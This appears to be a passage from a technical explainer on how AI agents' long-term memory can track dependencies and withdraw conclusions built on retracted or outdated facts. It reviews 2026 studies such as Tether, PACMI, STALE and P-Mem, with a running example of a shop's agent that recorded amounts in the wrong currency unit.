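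Before any cleaning, 32.2% of searches were contaminated. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced this to 28.0%. Deleting everything with any link to those papers reduced it to zero, but searches then missed up to 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect clean-up would have returned. In this store, at least, deleting too little did more harm than deleting too much. After the narrower deletion, searches also missed more of those results (10.7 points), probably because contaminated items displaced sound ones.

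Choudhary avoided most of both problems. When the model created an item, it also listed alternative sets of evidence for it, much like de Kleer's labels, and the item was kept if the retractions left at least one set intact. The lists for summaries were unreliable, so Choudhary removed every summary that cited a retracted paper and used the lists for everything else. This left 0.4% of searches contaminated and kept 99.9% of the correct results.

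To check the lists, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. For summaries affected by the retractions, the lists were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they indicated support that wasn't there. The model had listed evidence for single sentences, but the system treated that evidence as enough for the whole summary. When the model listed evidence separately for each sentence, its lists passed every check that gave a clear result. A harness could then delete the one sentence about euros from a summary of the shop's migration and keep the rest.

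This test measures what the model would still conclude, which may differ from what the papers establish. The model may, for example, repeat a withdrawn claim because it learned the claim in training.

The 1.6-point loss also depends on what the agent has stored. A research archive often has several papers on one subject, so losing one matters little. The shop has only one file of customer matches, though the agent could recreate it in five steps. Withdrawing too much becomes a serious problem when a lost record is hard to recreate, such as an answer from someone who has left the company.

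### Rebuilding the right value

One could rebuild the whole store without the false record instead of following the links. This would remove the retracted evidence, but comparing the new store with the old one wouldn't show which items had depended on that evidence. Choudhary found that two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items because the model made different choices each time. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items.

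Rebuilding can also replace one wrong value with another. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested values that an assistant calculates from many records, such as a list of everyone the user has met often enough to count as an important contact. After the records or the definition changed, four open models recalculated at most 25% of the affected values correctly, while an ordinary program got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50.0% right when it saw a selection of the records and 91.8% when it saw all of them. The shop's unpaid total is this kind of value, so the harness should add up the orders with a program instead of asking the model for a new figure.

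Sometimes the correct value is still in the store. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) describe a client's budget that was recorded as $30,000 and then changed to $50,000. If the user later says the change was a mistake, the memory should return to $30,000. To do this, the system must have kept the old figure and a link showing that the new one replaced it. In their tests, a memory with such links recovered the earlier value every time, and one that overwrote its records never did. If an earlier session had correctly saved "amounts are in cents" and the false memory had replaced it, withdrawing the false memory should restore the correct one.

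An agent may not need to store derived values. In Chu's tests on short records, agents that reread the documents adopted every new drug strength, and maintaining a repairable memory used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading. But agents that reread left out other drugs more often, so neither approach produced significantly more lists that were fully correct. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens with irrelevant documents, memory used fewer tokens in total than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but never fewer than rereading only the relevant documents. The shop's agent could check a receipt whenever it needs the currency unit, which takes one query and leaves no stored belief to withdraw. The conversion script would still be a derived record, so it would need its links.

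## Finding affected conclusions when only the original fault is reported

An agent often learns only what the original fault was. The shop's owner might write "the amount column is in cents" and nothing more. The agent's estimate of €240,000 is still in memory under "unpaid orders", and a request for a month-end report will retrieve it weeks later because the words match. Nothing in the owner's message, the estimate or the request links the fault to the estimate.

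### Records that were never true and records that stopped being true

The memory "the old shop system stores amounts in euros" was false when the agent wrote it. Other records are true when written, but a later change removes the reason to believe them. Suppose the agent tests its corrected loading script in January, after the repair, and saves "the loading script passes its test". On 1 March the billing provider changes its import format to expect euros instead of cents. The script now makes every order amount 100 times too large, but the provider's notice mentions only the format change.

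| | "The old system stores amounts in euros" | "The loading script passes its test" |
|---|---|---|
| True when the agent saved it | No | Yes |
| Answers a question about today | No | No |
| Answers a question about January | No | Yes |
| Past actions to check | All that relied on it | Those since 1 March |

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference with two kinds of time. Valid time is the period when a value was true, and recording time is when it entered the memory. The script's test result was valid from January to 1 March. The euro record has a recording time but was never valid.

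LEDGER treats the two times as the same. If the owner first mentioned the new format on 10 March, LEDGER would date the change to 10 March, and nine days of bad loads would look sound.

### The locality argument

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies records that stop being true. In one example, an assistant checks a software library, a component the library uses and the key that signs the component, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library, and the assistant finds a record that the library passed.

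The team argues that an ordinary memory can't handle this case reliably:

1. The memory retrieves a limited number of records for each request and shows them to the model exactly as stored.
2. Imagine two stores that differ only in their records about the key. One records that the key has failed, and the other doesn't.
3. A request about the library retrieves the same records from both stores, none of which concerns the key.
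4. The model gets the same input in both cases, so it makes the same decision, or chooses with the same probabilities.
5. Publishing is wrong if the key has failed, and refusing is wrong if it hasn't. The model can avoid both mistakes only by checking the library again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

The argument holds however capable the model is. It stops applying if a record about the key happens to reach the context, but the team found that this helped less than one might expect. In their tests, an agent with a plain memory of separate facts often relied on an outdated pass without checking. It published 645 of 657 objects with an outdated pass when its context contained nothing about the failed premise, and 199 of 318 when its context contained some record about that premise.

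### How Tether withdraws a verdict

An agent can usually see what a verdict depends on when it reaches that verdict, but if one of those things fails much later, the agent probably can no longer see the verdict. In Tether, the system the team built, the model that writes memories therefore lists in each verdict the exact versions of everything the verdict depends on.

The rule for whether an object $v$ passes is

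$$\text{pass}(v) = \text{own}(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \in P(v)} \text{pass}(u)$$

Here $\text{own}(v)$ means that nothing is wrong with the object itself, $P(v)$ is the set of things it directly depends on, and $\wedge$ means "and". A single failure anywhere up the chain makes the object fail. A library fails whenever its key fails, because it has no second justification like the one that supported the note about the business customer.

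Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. It withdraws a passing verdict if anything up the chain has failed, has no settled verdict or has a newer version on record. The agent then sees that the verdict is unsettled, but not why, and normally checks the object again. The search takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request and doesn't call a model.

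### Tether compared with other memories

To test this, the team built FALLOUT, which generates simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. The main test has 60 histories and 720 requests, each to publish a few objects. Every memory system received the same histories. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning mode off, acted as the agent.

The comparison includes three published systems. Mem0 extracts facts and lets a model update or delete them, A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti marks a fact as no longer valid when a newer one contradicts it. The table counts how often the agent published an object that failed only because of something it depended on.

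| Memory | Such objects published | Checks per object, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, withdrawing every earlier pass after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether used 37% fewer checks than checking everything. The savings came from unaffected objects, which needed an average of 0.15 checks each, while the agent rechecked nearly every object with a failure upstream. Withdrawing every pass was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

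A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. In a separate set of 20 histories, the team told the agent to rely on its memory. The agent then published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% for Tether. Graphiti's method doesn't fit this problem well because a failed key doesn't contradict the statement that a library once passed.

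Giving the plain memory more context helped only partly. When the models that wrote and read the memory were both given the whole store, the agent still published 25% of the affected objects.

### Missing links and unrecorded failures

The main test suits Tether because users state each dependency in the same session as the verdict. In the set of 20 histories, users sometimes state it in another session.

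| When the user stated the dependency | Links Tether recorded | Affected objects published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

A plain memory still did much worse, at 57% to 63%. Late dependencies are hard for Tether because the model has to go back and add a link to a verdict it has already stored. Even when it could see that verdict, it added only 162 of 236 links. When the team supplied all the true links, the overall rate in this set fell from 9.1% to 0.2%, so nearly all of Tether's errors here came from links it had failed to record.

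Long chains are more vulnerable to missing links. If each link goes missing with probability $p$, a chain of $d$ links stays whole with probability $(1-p)^d$. With $r_d$ for the plain memory's rate of unsafe publication at that distance, Tether's rate is roughly

$$r_d \times \left[1-(1-p)^d\right]$$

If 10% of links are lost, the rate at one link from the failure, where $r_d$ is 55%, should be about 5.5%. At three links, the chance of a broken chain is 27% and $r_d$ is about 71%, so the rate should be about 19%. When the team deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the links at random, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of all affected objects, respectively.

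Complete links don't help if nobody records the failure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and it also missed some links. With this model, Tether published 30% of the affected objects. The same model rechecked nearly everything when it used the three published systems, so they published almost none of the affected objects.

The team saw similar trouble when it replayed 24 real security notices about libraries for the Go programming language. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, Tether published no failing object. But when the user mentioned a notice while asking for something else, the agent published about two thirds of the directly affected versions. The shop's owner should therefore ask the agent to record the fault and recheck the amounts, instead of mentioning the fault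 in another request.

### Dependencies that nobody stated

FALLOUT's documents state every dependency, but nobody told the shop's agent that its estimate depended on the currency unit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to recover dependencies like this one from conversations. Their system, StateGraph, first looks for pairs of records where one might depend on the other, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". It then asks a model whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same.

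The estimate of €240,000 would not hold without the euro belief, so StateGraph should record a strict dependency and withdraw the estimate. The note that the buyer is a business would still hold because of the VAT number. If it is unclear whether a conclusion would still hold, StateGraph marks the record as uncertain.

The team tested this on 50 cases they wrote themselves. They scored the systems with F1, which is high only when a system finds most of the right items and few wrong ones. StateGraph scored 61.7% at finding links and 79.5% at finding the conclusions to withdraw, compared with 64.3% for the best existing memory system at finding those conclusions. Without the question about whether a record would survive, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 19.0% of sound records, up from 5.2%.

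These results are preliminary. The team ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs it made. The same model both proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar two-stage method that checks each suspected conflict against the original observations, and reports that the method may miss some dependencies.

### Degrees of validity in PACMI

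Withdrawing a record completely can be too blunt, since an outdated record may still answer a question about the past. In PACMI, Wang and colleagues give each record one of four states. Here is how they would apply after the billing provider's change on 1 March:

| State | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current decisions | The customer matches |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that changed | "The loading script passes its test" |
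| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | The decision to load April's orders with that script |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | "The billing system expects cents" |

PACMI first marks the replaced record as superseded. It then follows two kinds of link, marking whatever the replaced record supports as needing verification and any decision that used an affected record as historical only. If several routes lead to a record, that record gets the state furthest down the table. PACMI always keeps the original text and changes only how readily a search returns it.

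PACMI made 3 errors on 300 test questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions containing such an assumption. Without propagation along the links, it made 11 errors across all 300 questions, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3 (p = 0.057).

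The team's plausible explanation is that each case had only six older memories and the model saw five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new fact next to the old ones. The locality argument doesn't apply in such a small store. FALLOUT is better evidence about larger stores, where the context often doesn't contain both the notice and the affected verdict.

PACMI's tests also depended on correct links from the benchmark, and every case had the same two-link chain. The software has further states for contradicted and invalidated records, but the team didn't test them. The results therefore apply to records that became outdated, not to ones that were false from the start.

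### Noticing a change without being told

Sometimes nobody reports a fault at all, and the agent has to infer from new information that an old memory no longer holds. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios hidden in long chat histories. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The team asked three kinds of question:

- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
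- **With a false assumption:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Practical:** can you suggest a commute for this week?

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall. The table separates changes to the remembered fact, such as a new home city, from changes that affect it indirectly, such as the broken leg.

| Question | Same fact changed | Another fact changed |
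|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% |
| With a false assumption | 30% | 14% |
| Practical | 71% | 55% |

A model that recognises a fact as outdated when asked about it may still act on that fact when a request assumes it, as in "Load the April orders with the tested script". The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption. Even then, 99% of its answers were wrong, so finding the information wasn't the main obstacle.

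Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that determines which old memories still hold when new information arrives. It also searches for memories that information might affect indirectly. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it answered only 32% to 43% of the practical questions correctly.

### Undoing a mistaken correction

A correction can also be wrong. For example, the owner might discover that the billing provider's notice was about a different product and that the system still expects cents. The agent won't be able to restore its old record if it has overwritten it.

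Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, keeps replaced values and can restore them, as in the example of the client's budget. Several retractions in a row go back several values. The system also labels each replaced value "superseded" if it was outdated, "contradicted" if it was recorded wrongly, or "revoked" if it was withdrawn.

A memory system must keep the old value and have a way to recover it. In 140 tests, the team gave each system an object's location, a false update and then a retraction that didn't repeat the original location. P-Mem passed every test. Graphiti also kept the original location every time but never recovered it, because it has no operation that reopens a closed fact. A model that searched the original messages succeeded in 98% of cases when the retraction came immediately after the update, and in 92% when 32 unrelated events came between them.

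These tests used simple, uniform sentences. On more natural conversations, P-Mem's stored values produced correct answers 52.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the same small model read the original messages. P-Mem had missed updates mentioned in passing and had filed some facts under several names. Keeping the original messages therefore gives some protection against errors in the structured memory.

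LEDGER also keeps replaced values. It correctly answered 69 of 93 questions about the past, compared with 27 for Mem0, which overwrites them, and 74 for a model that read the whole history. But LEDGER treats every accepted correction as a change in the world. If a trusted source had recorded "euros" by mistake, LEDGER would still give "euros" as the answer for the period before the correction. Its rules also provide no way to reopen a closed value.

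Tether avoids the problem differently, by recomputing its withdrawals at each read instead of storing them. If a new check shows that the key is valid after all, the library's old verdict counts as a pass again, as long as nothing else it depends on is in doubt. When the team stored the withdrawals, unsafe publication of affected objects rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later memories then read verdicts that nobody had stated, and left more failed objects marked as passing.

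### Checking everything again

The simplest alternative is to trust no stored verdict and check everything before each action. This approach needs no links, and it was the only one with no unsafe publications in the main FALLOUT test. Wang and colleagues recommend it when links are incomplete and a single failure would be unacceptable.

Rechecking is also better when each check uses few tokens, because Tether uses extra tokens to write and read its memory. In the main test, Tether saved tokens overall only if a check used more than about 5,400 tokens. This threshold would fall towards 1,600 if the agent handled many more requests per history. The shop's agent can confirm the currency unit with one query and one receipt, so it should do that every time.

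Memory is more useful when checks are scarce. In a smaller FALLOUT test, the team allowed about half as many checks as there were objects. The agent without memory had to hold back 44% of the sound objects, while the agent with Tether held back 1 of 279.

Rechecking also requires a check that can detect the fault. FALLOUT's checking tool always gives the right answer and covers everything an object depends on. In the shop, the row counts matched at step 30 even though every amount was wrong, and repeating that check would have given the same result. A new check protects only the next action. The owner needs the recorded links or the log of sent messages to discover that the accountant already has a false estimate.
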